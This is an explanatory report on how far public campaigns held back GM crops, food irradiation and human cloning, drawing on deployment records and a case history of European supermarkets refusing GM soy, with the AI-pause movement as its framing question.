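# What grassroots campaigns against genetically modified crops, food irradiation and human cloning achieved, and what that suggests for slowing frontier AI

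## The three technologies and how a campaign's effect is judged

Public campaigns tried to stop genetically modified crops, food irradiation and human cloning, mostly between the 1980s and the early 2000s. Farmers now grow genetically modified crops widely in the Americas but hardly at all in Europe. Irradiated food is legal in dozens of countries but remains a small share of the food trade. Nobody has ever shown that a cloned child exists.

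People who want to slow the development of artificial intelligence have looked to these campaigns for lessons. In 2023 groups such as PauseAI began demonstrating for a halt to the development of AI models more powerful than existing ones, and Harrison's *Go Mobilize? Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* (2023) treated Europe's protests against modified crops as the closest precedent. Whether it is a good precedent depends partly on what the campaigners caused, which is hard to establish because a technology can fail after a protest for other reasons.

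### What the technologies are

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have changed by genetic engineering, usually by inserting a gene from another organism. According to the European Environment Agency's *Genetically modified organisms*, a survey from the late 1990s, breeders usually also add DNA from bacteria or viruses to carry the gene in and control it, and a "marker" gene, such as one for antibiotic resistance, to show whether the insertion worked. Critics also objected to the marker itself because they feared that it might pass to bacteria in the human gut.

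Researchers spliced genes into bacteria in 1973 and had modified a plant by 1982. The first commercial crops appeared by 1992. European field trials began in 1985–86, but GM food reached the European public only in 1996, when a GM tomato paste went on sale in Britain and the EU approved imports of a soybean from the American company Monsanto. Most of the early crops either tolerated a weedkiller, so that a farmer could spray the whole field, or produced their own insecticide. Developers promised higher yields, less spraying and lower labour costs, all of which benefit farmers. Shoppers got, at best, slightly cheaper food, and Harrison counts this as a main reason why the European public saw little to lose by refusing GM food.

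Food irradiation means passing food, often already packed, through a beam of gamma rays, X-rays or electrons. The radiation breaks up the DNA of bacteria and insects so they cannot multiply, and it stops potatoes and onions from sprouting. It does not make the food radioactive. The effect depends on the dose, which is measured in grays (one gray is one joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of food). IFST's *Food Irradiation* (2022), a briefing from a professional body of food scientists, gives doses of 50 to 150 grays to prevent sprouting, 2,000 to 5,000 to control germs in chicken and 10,000 or more to sterilise spices. Even 10,000 grays is not much energy. *What is Food Irradiation and Why is it Important?*, from the UN's atomic agency, the IAEA, compares it to boiling two tablespoons of water for each kilogram treated. The idea dates from the 1890s, but large-scale practical work came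 in the 1950s and 1960s, when the US Army tried the method on rations and a British government laboratory studied low doses.

Human cloning starts with a procedure called nuclear transplantation. A scientist removes the nucleus of an egg cell, puts in the nucleus of a body cell from an existing person, and stimulates the egg to divide. After some days the embryo is a ball of 64 to 200 cells. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place the embryo in a uterus in the hope of giving someone a child who shares a chosen person's DNA. In research cloning (also called therapeutic cloning), scientists take the embryo apart at four or five days to obtain stem cells, which they hope to turn into tissue that a patient's body won't reject. Newspapers used "human cloning" for both, and the confusion had political consequences. All of this was speculative until February 1997, when Scottish scientists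 announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell.

### What scientists concluded about safety

The fullest assessment of GM food is the US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), which found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale posed a different risk to human health than conventionally bred ones. The committee added that subtle or long-term effects are inherently difficult to detect. Its twenty members reviewed animal studies and allergy tests and, according to Agri-Pulse's *NAS study backs safety of GMO foods* (2016), also compared the health of North Americans, who had eaten GM food for two decades, with that of Europeans, who had not. That comparison would probably reveal a large harm, but the two populations differ in too many other ways for it to reveal a small one.

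The American campaign group Food & Water Watch rejected the verdict, complaining that the Academy took money from biotechnology firms and chose authors who favoured the technology, according to HealthDay's *Genetically Modified Crops Are Safe, Analysis Finds* (2016). HealthDay lists this report's funders as charitable foundations, the US Department of Agriculture and the Academy itself. A better point in the campaigners' favour is that most of the reassuring evidence came after the protest. In the late 1990s, when Europeans made up their minds, the European Environment Agency thought it "not possible to evaluate the environmental effects" because so few GM crops had been grown in Europe.

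Irradiated food has a longer record of study. The IAEA, which also promotes the technique, calls it completely safe. EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, was slightly more reserved when it reviewed the evidence in 2011. It found no microbiological risk to consumers and noted that most of the chemicals irradiation forms in food also form during heating. But it could not explain why cats that ate only feed irradiated at extremely high doses had developed neurological problems, and it asked for more research on whether this is relevant to humans. The IFST briefing adds a doubt about long-term exposure to one group of by-products, the 2-alkylcyclobutanones, but says there is no cause for immediate concern while Europeans eat so little irradiated food. Irradiation destroys some vitamins, but the losses are similar to those from canning or drying.

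Campaigners also worried that processors would irradiate dirty food rather than keep it clean, a concern that toxicology could not settle. The EU's own Scientific Committee on Food shared this concern, and insisted in an opinion on the website of the European Commission (2020) that irradiation must not be used to cover up negligent handling.

By contrast, scientists opposed cloning a person. The National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) called it "dangerous and likely to fail", and its panel unanimously backed a legal ban. The panel based this on results in animals, where only a small percentage of attempts succeeded, many clones died in the womb, some of them late, and those born alive were often abnormal. Cloning also carried serious risks for the mother and for the many women who would have to supply eggs. The panel wanted the ban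 reviewed within five years, but reconsidered only if the method had become safe and a national debate favoured reopening the question. It did not see the same case against research cloning, which it wanted to keep legal.

The panel chose not to consider whether cloning a person would be wrong if it were safe. Many others had already said that it would be. Their objections, such as that a child should not be made as a copy of someone else, would apply however safe the technique became. Reproductive cloning therefore faced both a moral objection and a medical one, and the medical one came from the profession that would have had to do the work. Opponents of GM crops and irradiation never had comparable support. Because opponents of cloning did, it is harder to tell how much their campaign added.

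### The campaigners

Environmental groups, of which Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth were the best known, led the fight against GM crops. They feared that modified plants would cross with wild relatives, harm other species and make farming more dependent on chemicals. Small farmers joined them because they were worried about control of seed. The so-called Terminator technology, which would prevent farmers from replanting seed saved from the previous crop, became a symbol of their fears. Consumer groups wanted labels on both GM and irradiated food and the right to refuse it. They also pressed the argument that irradiation could mask poor hygiene.

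Anti-nuclear groups opposed food irradiation because many irradiation plants use radioactive cobalt or caesium. The groups saw each such plant as one more nuclear installation.

Churches played some part in the campaign against GM crops and a much larger part in the one against cloning, where many of them objected to creating embryos and even more to destroying them. Feminist groups warned that women would have to undergo hormone treatment to provide eggs, a danger that the National Research Council's panel also recognised. Disability groups saw cloning as a step towards deciding in advance what sort of people should be born. Some of these allies wanted to ban only cloned babies, while others wanted to ban cloned embryos too, which patients and researchers organised to oppose. The witness list for a U.S. Senate hearing in the 107th Congress (2001–2002) includes both the director of the International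 Center for Technology Assessment, a critic of biotechnology, and a speaker for the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research.

### Four places to stop a technology

A campaign may try to stop the research, legal approval, sale or use of a technology, and one of these can often go ahead without another. Under EU law in the 1990s, experimental plantings of GM crops were licensed separately from marketing. By late 1998 there had been more than 1,300 field trials, but only one GM food crop, an insect-resistant maize, was being grown commercially. GM products could also be sold without being grown locally. Britons could buy GM tomato paste although no British farmer had grown the tomatoes, and European mills could import GM soybeans that European farmers were not allowed to plant.

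The three campaigns had their effects at different stages. In Europe, GM crops met resistance at approval and sale, while experiments continued. Many countries approved food irradiation, but sales stalled because few shops wanted irradiated food. The most widely agreed laws on human cloning forbid using it to start a pregnancy, and several countries permit the research that comes before that. Research did not stop worldwide in any of the three cases. This matters for efforts to halt the training of AI models, because training belongs to the research stage.

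### The problem of cause

In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea. Greenpeace called a boycott, and drivers, especially Germans, avoided Shell's petrol stations. Sales fell, and within weeks Shell gave up the plan. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998), a review of research on what social movements achieve, uses this apparently clear success to show how hard it is to attribute an outcome to a campaign, since one cannot rule out in advance that someone else, such as a politician, changed Shell's mind.

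There is far more room for doubt about whether protest held back these three technologies, because each had problems that would have held it back anyway. Shoppers had little reason to want GM food. Irradiation needs a costly shielded facility, turns fatty fish rancid, spoils the taste of milk, and competes with refrigeration, heat and fumigants. Most cloning attempts fail.

Campaigns can just as easily get too little credit. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects technologies that governments and firms delayed or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft and radiological weapons. Maas finds that cost, political infighting and doubts about feasibility explain many of these cases, and that public pressure explains a few. But Maas warns that once a technology is gone, people tend to assume it could never have worked, and so they overlook the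 cases where somebody chose to stop.

To judge a campaign's effect, we need to know what would have happened without it. Suppose a supermarket chain sells irradiated strawberries, protesters picket its shops in May, and it drops the strawberries in June. If the strawberries were selling badly and the chain would have dropped them by August anyway, the pickets ended sales two months early, but if they were selling well, the pickets may have ended sales years early.

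Harrison's companion essay, *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), defines the effect of protests as the probability of the outcome with them minus its probability without them. An early version subtracted the probability without protests from 100 per cent, because the event had happened. Harrison changed this after a reader objected that an event can happen without having been certain, so the method always gives protesters too much credit. Harrison estimates that protests raised the probability of Europe's halt to new GM approvals in the late 1990s by 30 to 50 percentage points. If the halt had a 40 per cent chance without protests, it would have had a 70 to 90 per cent chance with them. The estimate is an informed guess by someone who has joined AI protests and says so. It is useful mainly as a rough indication of size, and suggests that protests had a large effect but were far from the only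 factor.

In process tracing, the investigator works out which steps should have occurred in the case if each explanation were true, then checks whether they happened and in the right order. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) sorts the evidence by how much it can prove. In the strawberry example, minutes showing that the board decided in April, before any picket, would rule out the protest explanation. Minutes showing a June decision would leave it possible but unconfirmed, because poor sales would fit June as well. Collier calls this a hoop test. A memo in which the head of buying orders the fruit off the shelves to be rid of the pickets is a "smoking gun". It would confirm that the protest mattered, but its absence would prove little, since managers don't write everything down. A folder of press cuttings about the protest is only weak evidence, a "straw in the wind". The strongest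 evidence would be minutes recording that the fruit was profitable, that the supplier had offered a better price, and that the board dropped it solely because of the pickets. Those minutes would confirm the protest explanation and rule out every rival, but archives seldom contain such a document.

Collier concedes that how evidence is classified depends on what the investigator already believes, so one scholar may see a smoking gun where another sees only a straw in the wind. More than one explanation can also be true. A chain under pressure gives up a product more readily if it was earning little, and in that case the pickets and the poor sales both help explain the decision.

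### What each kind of evidence can show

Deployment records (hectares planted, tonnes treated, births claimed) show whether a technology was held back, where and for how long, but not why. They come first because there is no point in looking for reasons until we know that the technology was held back.

Case histories can help explain a campaign's outcome, but they inherit the bias of whoever was willing to talk. *In the Corridors and in the Streets* (Parks, 2008) traces four campaigns aimed at the EU, including one about rules for growing GM and ordinary crops side by side. It relies mainly on campaigners' publications and two dozen interviews with them, and Parks acknowledges that this risks exaggerating their part. To reduce that risk, Parks adopts five checks from Giugni: gathering evidence on all the other actors, allowing for the political setting, comparing cases, following the causal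 chain through time, and including campaigns that achieved nothing. Admirers of successful protests most often skip the last check. Even careful histories may disagree. The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies social movements, looked at four historical cases and found that historians had not agreed on whether certain factors were even present, or on how much they mattered.

Comparisons between countries or firms come closest to showing what would have happened without a campaign. If a second supermarket chain with similar customers and no pickets kept selling the strawberries, the case that the pickets had an effect is much stronger. The comparison is weaker when the two cases differ in other ways. Two chains in the same town are easier to compare than Europe and the United States, which differ in their regulators, farms and food scares as well as in their protesters.

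Surveys record what people say they think at a given moment, which may not match what they buy or how they vote. A rise in opposition after a campaign could also have been caused by newspaper coverage or an unrelated scandal. In an experiment, a researcher can show one randomly chosen group a message about health risks and another a message about injustice, and be confident that any difference in their answers comes from the message. But participants read alone and usually answer within minutes, whereas supermarket buyers and ministers made the decisions that held back GM food.

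## Deployment records: what was grown, irradiated and cloned

### GM crops in the field

Farmers planted 216 million hectares of GM crops in 2025, an area about the size of Saudi Arabia. That was 2.5 per cent more than in 2024 and the highest figure in the market research firm AgbioInvestor's series, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026). ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotech crops, counts differently and put the 2024 total at 218.71 million hectares, as quoted in Human Progress' *The Global Proliferation of GM Crops*. The two counts for 2024 differ by about 8 million hectares, more than a hundred times the area of GM crops in the whole EU.

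Soybeans cover 49 per cent of the world's GM area and maize 35 per cent, with cotton and oilseed rape on most of the rest, according to the Japanese agriculture ministry's chart *ＧＭ農作物の栽培面積の推移* (2026). In the countries that grow them, GM varieties generally take up nine-tenths or more of the land under each crop. The United States (75.4 million hectares in 2024), Brazil (67.9 million) and Argentina (23.8 million) together planted about four-fifths of the total, based on figures in Seed World's *Adoption Record* (2025). Most GM land is now in developing countries, which had 57 per cent of the area in 2024, according to ISAAA's *Developing Nations Drive Global GM Crop Growth* (2026), and in 2025 China's GM area grew by 79 per cent.

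EU farmers grew 70,317 hectares of GM crops in 2024. Anses' *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026), from the French food safety agency, puts 69,411 of them in Spain and 906 in Portugal. The whole area was planted with MON810, a maize that resists the corn borer, a stalk-tunnelling caterpillar. The EU authorised MON810 in April 1998, and it is still the only GM crop that EU farmers may plant. In *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), Guerrero (2025) expected Spain to plant almost 70,000 hectares again in 2025.

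That is about 0.03 per cent of the world's GM area. The EU has six or seven per cent of the world's cropland, so the gap is far too large for farm size or climate alone to explain. Part of the gap comes from the mix of crops, since Europe grows little soy or cotton. But Europe grows a great deal of maize, and even when the MON810 area was larger, around 2020, it was only one per cent of the EU's maize area. The restriction has also lasted. In 2008 seven member states were still growing GM crops commercially, as Henard, Achilles and Williams reported for the USDA that year, and now two are.

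### Field trials

Experiments continued after the approvals stopped, but on a much smaller scale. *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual* (Henard, Rehder and Williams, 2012) describes the EU as a leader in GM research until the 1990s. Anyone planting an experimental GM crop outdoors had to notify a national authority first, so the trials are easy to count. Notifications peaked in 1997–98, and a 2003 review by Lheureux and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that they had fallen by about three-quarters by 2001.

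They have not recovered. Guerrero calls the number of notifications in Spain, the EU country friendliest to GM crops, "very low", and names only three organisations that notified open-field trials in 2025, one each for rice, soybeans and maize. Guerrero says this is because nobody wants to develop a crop for Spanish conditions with so little prospect of selling it. If that is right, blocking approval can, after a few years, reduce research that is still legal. But the reduction is in research aimed at the blocked market, and a company can still develop the same trait for Iowa or Mato Grosso.

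### GM feed

European livestock farmers buy GM crops in bulk. The EU imported 10.5 million tonnes of soybeans and 14.6 million tonnes of soybean meal between 1 July 2025 and 24 April 2026, according to Commission data in UkrAgroConsult's *European Union reduced imports of oilseeds and their processed products* (2026). Together, that is about 55 kilograms per EU resident. The soybean total had reached 12.95 million tonnes by 9 June, according to UkrAgroConsult's *EU reduced imports of oilseeds and their processed products by 7%* (2026).

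Customs figures don't separate GM soy from other soy. In a 2020 report summarised by ISAAA, the USDA estimated that 90 to 95 per cent of the EU's imported soy products were GM. If that share still holds, Europe imported around 23 million tonnes of GM soy in those ten months. The USDA also estimated that just over 20 per cent of the EU's 10 to 20 million tonnes of imported maize products were GM.

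The trade is not fading either. Soy imports were somewhat lower than a season earlier, but eFeedLink's *EU to receive nearly 20 million tonnes of soybean meal in 2025/26* (2026) gives a USDA forecast of 19.5 million tonnes of meal for the full season, close to the previous year's ten-year high of 20.6 million. Shoppers seldom notice this, because EU law requires no label on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed. In Spain, according to Guerrero, most food manufacturers have removed GM ingredients from their products to avoid labelling them. Europe therefore restricted GM planting severely, GM ingredients in food to a large extent, and GM feed barely at all.

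### Irradiated food

EU plants irradiated about 15,000 tonnes of food in 2005 and about 2,100 tonnes a year in 2022–23, a fall of 86 per cent. The European Commission's reports each covered one year up to 2015 and two years after that, so a reader who compares the totals directly would think that irradiation rose after 2015.

| Period | Tonnes reported | Tonnes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about 15,000 | about 15,000 |
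| 2010 | 9,263 | 9,263 |
| 2015 | 5,686 | 5,686 |
| 2018–19 | 7,832 | 3,916 |
| 2020–21 | 5,029 | 2,515 |
| 2022–23 | almost 4,200 | about 2,100 |

*Consensus Document on Food Irradiation* (Koutchma, Keener and Kotilainen, 2018), which argues for wider use of the method, gives the 2005 and 2015 figures. The 2010 figure is from the European Commission's *Food and food ingredients treated with ionising radiation for the year 2010* (2012), and the last three are from Food Safety News' *Use of food irradiation in Europe drops again*. Britain's one approved plant treated no food even in 2010, so the country's departure from the EU does not explain the fall.

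Most of the food still irradiated in the EU is frogs' legs. Their share of the tonnage rose from 48 per cent in 2010 to 76 per cent in 2020–21, based on figures in the European Commission's *Food and food ingredients treated with ionising radiation for the years 2020-2021* (2023). The amount of frogs' legs irradiated fell by more than half over that time, from about 4,400 tonnes to 1,900 a year, but everything else fell faster. Herbs and spices are the only foods approved for irradiation under EU-wide rules, and they fell by 80 per cent, from 1,470 tonnes to about 290 a year, so a ban can't explain their decline.

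The series also depends heavily on one Belgian plant, which treated 83 per cent of the EU's irradiated food in 2020–21 and 70 per cent in 2022–23. If that plant lost one or two customers, the drop would look like a European trend. The number of approved plants has hardly changed (24 in 2010, 23 in 2023), but an irradiation plant can stay open with very little food to treat because it can also sterilise syringes and dressings.

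The most recent reliable figures for the United States are from 2010, when the country irradiated 103,000 tonnes of food, according to Koutchma and colleagues. Spices made up 80,000 tonnes, fruit and vegetables 15,000, and meat and poultry 8,000. The total was only about 330 grams per American, roughly the weight of a few jars of spice. The EU irradiated 9,263 tonnes that year, or less than 20 grams per resident.

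China irradiates more food than any other country, though nobody seems to know how much. Koutchma and colleagues give about 600,000 tonnes for 2015 and mention an estimate of a million by 2018. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Research on irradiated food status and consumer acceptance*, give two figures for 2016, more than 500,000 tonnes and close to a million, and add that China accounts for over a third of the world total. The IAEA put that world total at about a million tonnes a year in 2025. The Chinese and world totals can't both be about a million tonnes, because the United States alone was treating 100,000 tonnes. A Chinese total of 350,000 to 700,000 tonnes would fit the other figures better.

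China's irradiation capacity is growing. Wang and colleagues report that at the end of 2019 the country had just over 50 high-energy electron accelerators capable of treating food, including those under construction. The International Irradiation Association's *The Development of the Radiation Processing Industry in China* (2026) counts about 212 in operation at the end of 2024. These machines also sterilise medical devices, and the association publishes no food tonnage, so their number is only a rough guide to how much food they treat. The IAEA reports that Sichuan's processors irradiated more than 130,000 tonnes of one popular snack, spicy chicken feet, in the years after 2012. EU plants would need about sixty years to treat that much food at their present rate.

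World tonnage has therefore more than doubled since 2005, when it was 405,000 tonnes, while Europe's has fallen sharply. Europe's share was just under 4 per cent in 2005, calculated from regional figures in *New Strategies and Artificial Intelligence Methods for the Mitigation of Toxigenic Fungi*, a review of ways to control moulds in food. It is now about 0.2 per cent. But irradiated food is still a small part of the food supply everywhere. Wang and colleagues put China's food consumption at 3 million tonnes a day, so even the highest estimate of what China irradiates in a year equals only eight hours of consumption.

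### Cloned animals and people

No birth of a cloned person has been verified. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced that a cloned girl had been born, but it never allowed the genetic test that would have shown whether she was a clone. A secret birth is possible in principle, but it would have had to stay secret for years, and the people most likely to attempt one have mostly wanted publicity.

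Animal cloning, by contrast, is a small business. The Texan company ViaGen clones pet dogs for about $50,000, and in 2016 the Argentine polo player Adolfo Cambiaso won a major tournament riding six clones of the same mare. Breeders also clone prize cattle. The use of cloning varies from place to place. Spanish laboratories have cloned animals for research, but Guerrero found no commercial production of cloned animals for food in Spain.

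The success rate in cloning sheep gives an idea of how hard it would be to clone a person. To make Dolly, Ian Wilmut's team at the Roslin Institute in Scotland reconstructed 277 eggs, each with the nucleus of an udder cell from an adult sheep. Only 29 grew into embryos fit to transfer. The team placed those in 13 ewes, and one lamb was born. That is a success rate of 0.4 per cent per egg and 3 per cent per transferred embryo, compared with about 25 per cent per transferred embryo in British fertility clinics. Hormone treatment for IVF typically yields about ten eggs per woman, so 277 human eggs would require nearly thirty donors.

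Monkeys are a closer guide to humans, and attempts to clone them failed for two decades after Dolly. In 2018 a team at the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai reported two healthy long-tailed macaques cloned from fetal cells. It had transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers, a success rate of 2.5 per cent. When the team used cells from an adult monkey, it transferred 181 embryos into 42 surrogates, and the only two infants born died soon afterwards. The adult-cell result matters more here because reproductive cloning starts from the cells of someone already born. In 2024 researchers at the same institute described a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years. They had made 113 embryos and, in the ones they transferred, replaced the tissue that forms the placenta, which is often defective in clones.

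So a technical barrier would have stopped most attempts to clone a person in the early 2000s, whatever the law allowed, but it might not have lasted. Cloning dogs had looked hopeless too. In 2005 a team in Seoul transferred 1,095 cloned embryos into 123 dogs and got only one puppy that survived infancy, yet within a few years companies were taking orders from pet owners. That progress took a great many failed attempts, which harmed the surrogate dogs. Nobody has been free to fail that often with women and babies. The absence of cloned human births therefore reflects both the difficulty of the technique and a refusal to do the experiments that might have overcome it, and we can't tell from the number of births how much each contributed.

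### What Europe's restriction cost

Park and colleagues, in *The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops on farm income* (2011), estimated that EU restrictions on GM crops were costing farmers between 443 million and 929 million euros a year. They calculated that farmers' margins would rise by this much if they could plant GM maize, cotton, soybeans, oilseed rape and sugar beet wherever these would bring an agronomic benefit. Even the upper figure is under 2 per cent of what the EU was then spending on farm support.

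An estimate of this kind assumes that someone would have bought the harvest at the normal price. With food manufacturers avoiding GM ingredients, a European farmer who switched to GM oilseed rape might have had to sell it at a discount, and neighbours with conventional crops would have had to pay to keep the two apart. The true loss to farmers could therefore well have been smaller than estimated. But the estimate covers only Europe. Robert Paarlberg, a political scientist, argued in *Starved for Science* (2008) that European attitudes also helped to keep GM crops from African farmers, who are much poorer. If he is right, the largest losses may have been outside Europe.

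### Displacement and other reasons for a low number

Some of the GM cultivation that disappeared from Europe may have moved elsewhere. Brazil exported a record 23.3 million tonnes of soybean meal in 2025, and the EU took more than half of it, according to S&P Global's *Brazil soybean meal exports reach record in 2025 amid growing EU demand* (2026). Land use is easier to estimate for the whole soybeans that the EU imports, which totalled 10.5 million tonnes between July and April. At a yield of about three tonnes a hectare, the GM beans among them would have needed around 3 million hectares, some forty times the area of GM maize in Spain and Portugal.

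Europe has never grown enough protein to feed its animals, so its farmers depended on imported soy long before anyone had modified it. Protest therefore did not push those fields out of Europe. When farmers in the Americas switched to GM soy, European buyers kept buying it. People who opposed GM crops for their effects on land and wildlife gained little, because the planting went ahead on another continent.

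Research and breeding are a better example of displacement. USDA's *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual* (2020) reports that many Belgian plant-breeding companies had moved at least part of their work by 2020, and blames the EU's cumbersome rules. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in much of Europe. The USDA has an interest in blaming EU rules because it works to open European markets to American crops, and a departing company may prefer to blame the public rather than its own sales forecasts. But both accounts fit the timing of the collapse in field trials.

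There is much less sign that irradiation moved abroad to supply Europeans. China's irradiated food is mainly for Chinese consumers, according to Wang and colleagues. Food inspectors in 20 EU countries tested 7,205 samples in 2022–23 and found that 51 broke the rules, mostly through wrong labels or forbidden irradiation. Inspectors don't choose samples at random, so this 0.7 per cent is not an estimate for all food on sale, but a large hidden trade would probably have produced more than 51 cases. Open Legal Blog Archive's *EU evaluates food irradiation rules as usage declines* (2021) attributes the decline in EU use mainly to companies' fear that shoppers would refuse food labelled "irradiated", and says nobody has shown that they would.

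The area planted with genetically modified maize can fall and recover for reasons other than a campaign's success and collapse, as the Spanish figures suggest. The EU's MON810 area fell from about 112,000 hectares around 2020 to 48,225 in 2023, then rose by 46 per cent in a single year. Guerrero attributes these changes largely to water. When reservoirs ran low, farmers switched from maize to sunflowers, which need less irrigation, or to more profitable trees such as almonds. Maize came back when the reservoirs filled up.

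MON810 is also worth its price only where the corn borer is a serious pest, which is why three-quarters of Spain's crop is in the Ebro basin. It is an old product that seed companies have little incentive to keep supplying. Besides Spain and Portugal, seven EU countries, including Romania, Sweden and the Czech Republic, chose not to ban GM cultivation when they had the chance, yet their farmers grow none. So some European farmers would not have planted this maize even without a ban. Planting records can't show whether the same farmers would have planted herbicide-tolerant soy or sugar beet, because nobody in the EU has been allowed to sell them the seed.

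## Case history: how European supermarkets dropped GM ingredients

EU law allowed food companies to use Monsanto's GM soybean from 1996, but it is rare in European food, apart from animal feed, because supermarkets refused it. Most of them made that decision between March 1998 and early 2000.

### From the first soy shipments to Iceland's pledge

The GM tomato paste that British shops began selling in 1996 caused no trouble. The cans were conspicuously labelled, stood beside ordinary paste and cost about 18 per cent less by weight, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*.

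Soy arrived with no such label. Coss (1999) reported in the newspaper European Voice that soy derivatives were in 60 to 70 per cent of processed foods. American traders mixed GM and ordinary beans before shipping them. In 1996 Monsanto and the American Soybean Association told British food retailers that they would not keep the two apart, according to The Nation's *The Politics of Food*, an account written in late 1999. A store could therefore offer its customers a choice only if it found another supplier.

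Campaigners asked supermarkets to label GM food and then to stop selling it. In February 1998 the Soil Association, which represents organic farmers, called on them to start labelling immediately and end sales by 2000 (Champness 1998, *Soil Association challenges supermarkets to ban GM foods*). Activists pulled up trial crops and handed out leaflets at supermarkets, and customers wrote letters.

Iceland, a British frozen-food retailer, was the first chain to act. The Nation reports that at a meeting in September 1997, a biotechnology executive called Iceland's technical manager, Bill Wadsworth, "a backward European who doesn't like change". A few weeks later Wadsworth flew to Brazil, where farmers did not yet grow GM soy, and began setting up a separate supply. In March 1998 Iceland announced that all its own-brand food would be free of GM ingredients from 1 May. It hired an American laboratory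 to test the soy at several stages, but the head of the British government's advisory committee on novel foods doubted that tests could find traces in highly processed food, according to New Scientist's *End of the Germ Line* (1998). The guarantee therefore depended heavily on knowing where the beans came from.

Iceland's founder, Malcolm Walker, writes in *We really were Doing It Right on GM food* (2019) that dropping GM ingredients was "very much my personal decision", that it offended him to see shoppers denied a choice, and that the move raised sales. Iceland was a small chain among much bigger ones, and The Independent described its strategy as surviving by being different. Some of the pressure on the other chains came from Iceland, which took out newspaper advertisements on 1 May that called consumers "guinea pigs" and urged them to lobby their MPs and other supermarkets, according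 to Farmers Weekly's *Iceland lobbies against GM foods in newspaper ads* (1998).

It is unclear how much the campaigners influenced Walker's decision. The Soil Association's appeal, about three weeks before his announcement, can't have been the cause, because Wadsworth had been arranging supplies since the previous autumn. Customers' letters are a more likely cause. The Independent reported that Walker had received hundreds, and called him a long-term member of Greenpeace. Walker says he joined only so that he could introduce himself as a fellow supporter to people who confused his company with the country and wrote to complain about whaling. He says he met Greenpeace's British director, Peter Melchett, at the launch in March 1998. If so, Greenpeace probably influenced Iceland through the public concern it had helped to create, and not by direct negotiation. Walker may misremember events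 in his own favour, though. He takes credit for the term "Frankenstein food", but an American professor of English had written of "Frankenfood" in 1992.

### The withdrawals of 1999

Most of the other supermarkets took about a year to follow Iceland, though Walker recalls that they did so "very quickly". UK Parliament's *Iceland and Genetically Modified Food* (1998) records that 45 MPs signed a motion calling on other stores to copy Iceland. But Safeway replied that it had helped pioneer GM food and would simply label it, according to Farmers Weekly's *Iceland pledge GM-free food* (1998).

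During that year GM food became a national scandal in Britain. Monsanto ran an advertising campaign in the summer of 1998 that irritated many of the people it was meant to persuade. In August a television documentary featured Arpad Pusztai, a scientist who claimed that GM potatoes had stunted rats and damaged their immune systems. Pusztai's institute called the work flawed and he lost his job, but the tabloids took up the story. The big chains did not follow Iceland in 1998, so its example was not enough on its own.

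Marks & Spencer announced that it was removing GM ingredients from all its food, and Sainsbury's followed. In mid-March 1999 both joined a buying consortium whose other members included Carrefour of France, Delhaize of Belgium, Superquinn of Ireland and Esselunga of Italy. The members promised to buy non-GM ingredients for their own-brand products. *Farm inputs under pressure from the European food industry* (Levidow and Bijman, 2002) explains that these rivals cooperated because common standards made supplies interchangeable and stopped the chains from competing to adopt ever stricter definitions of "non-GM". Most of the stores charged nothing extra.

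Tesco, Britain's largest chain, and the food manufacturer Unilever both gave in on 27 April. Only hours earlier, a cabinet minister, Jack Cunningham, had defended GM food before a parliamentary committee (Waugh 1999, *Tesco and Unilever ban GM products banned*). Tesco had been criticised as the last big chain to hold out. It now agreed to search for non-GM supplies with Greenpeace, and Melchett immediately named Nestlé as the next company that should act.

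Manufacturers had less reason than supermarkets to fear a store-wide boycott, but their products sat on the same shelves. Once a supermarket's own biscuits were GM-free, the branded biscuits beside them looked worse. Unilever decided in 1999 to drop GM ingredients in Britain, and in May 2000 it stopped using them throughout its European production. Nestlé promised to exclude them where the public demanded it, but didn't list the countries.

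The refusals soon affected American farmers. Within days of the consortium's launch, grain buyers at a conference in San Francisco warned farmers that their GM crops might not sell in Europe, and large traders such as Cargill later began to separate GM from non-GM stocks. American soy exports to Europe fell from $2.1 billion in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 1999, according to The Nation. Soybean prices also fell sharply in those years, so the boycott accounts for only part of the drop in exports.

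### Why the supermarkets gave way

Scholars of social movements had usually explained a movement's success by how open the government was to it. The sociologist Rachel Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, argued that industry structure also mattered and was a primary reason the European campaign worked. She defined this structure as the economic, organisational and cultural features that make companies easier or harder to influence. Schurman and William Munro developed the argument in a 2010 book, *Fighting for the Future of Food*, which Mohorčich (2018) summarises in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*.

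Seed companies sell to farmers, whose crops pass through traders and manufacturers to supermarkets and then shoppers, and each seller depends on the next buyer. Monsanto needed supermarkets to accept its soybeans, but supermarkets could get soy elsewhere. A refusal by supermarkets therefore reduced demand at the earlier stages, so campaigners could focus on persuading a few buyers instead of thousands of farmers.

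Campaigners had few buyers to persuade, because two decades of mergers had left a small number of large chains in control of European food retailing. Each chain was powerful enough to make its suppliers change their recipes. The chains also competed fiercely, often on the quality of their food, and none wanted to be the last one selling something its rivals had publicly rejected. In the United States, traders and manufacturers were more concentrated than shops, so shops had less power over them.

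Own-brand products made the chains even more vulnerable. Shoppers who dislike an ingredient in a branded soup blame the manufacturer, but if the soup carries the supermarket's name, they blame the supermarket, and the damage can spread to thousands of other products with the same name. The supermarket also chooses the ingredients in its own-brand products, so it can't claim to have no control over them. Marks & Spencer, which then sold only its own brand, was among the first large chains to drop GM ingredients after Iceland did.

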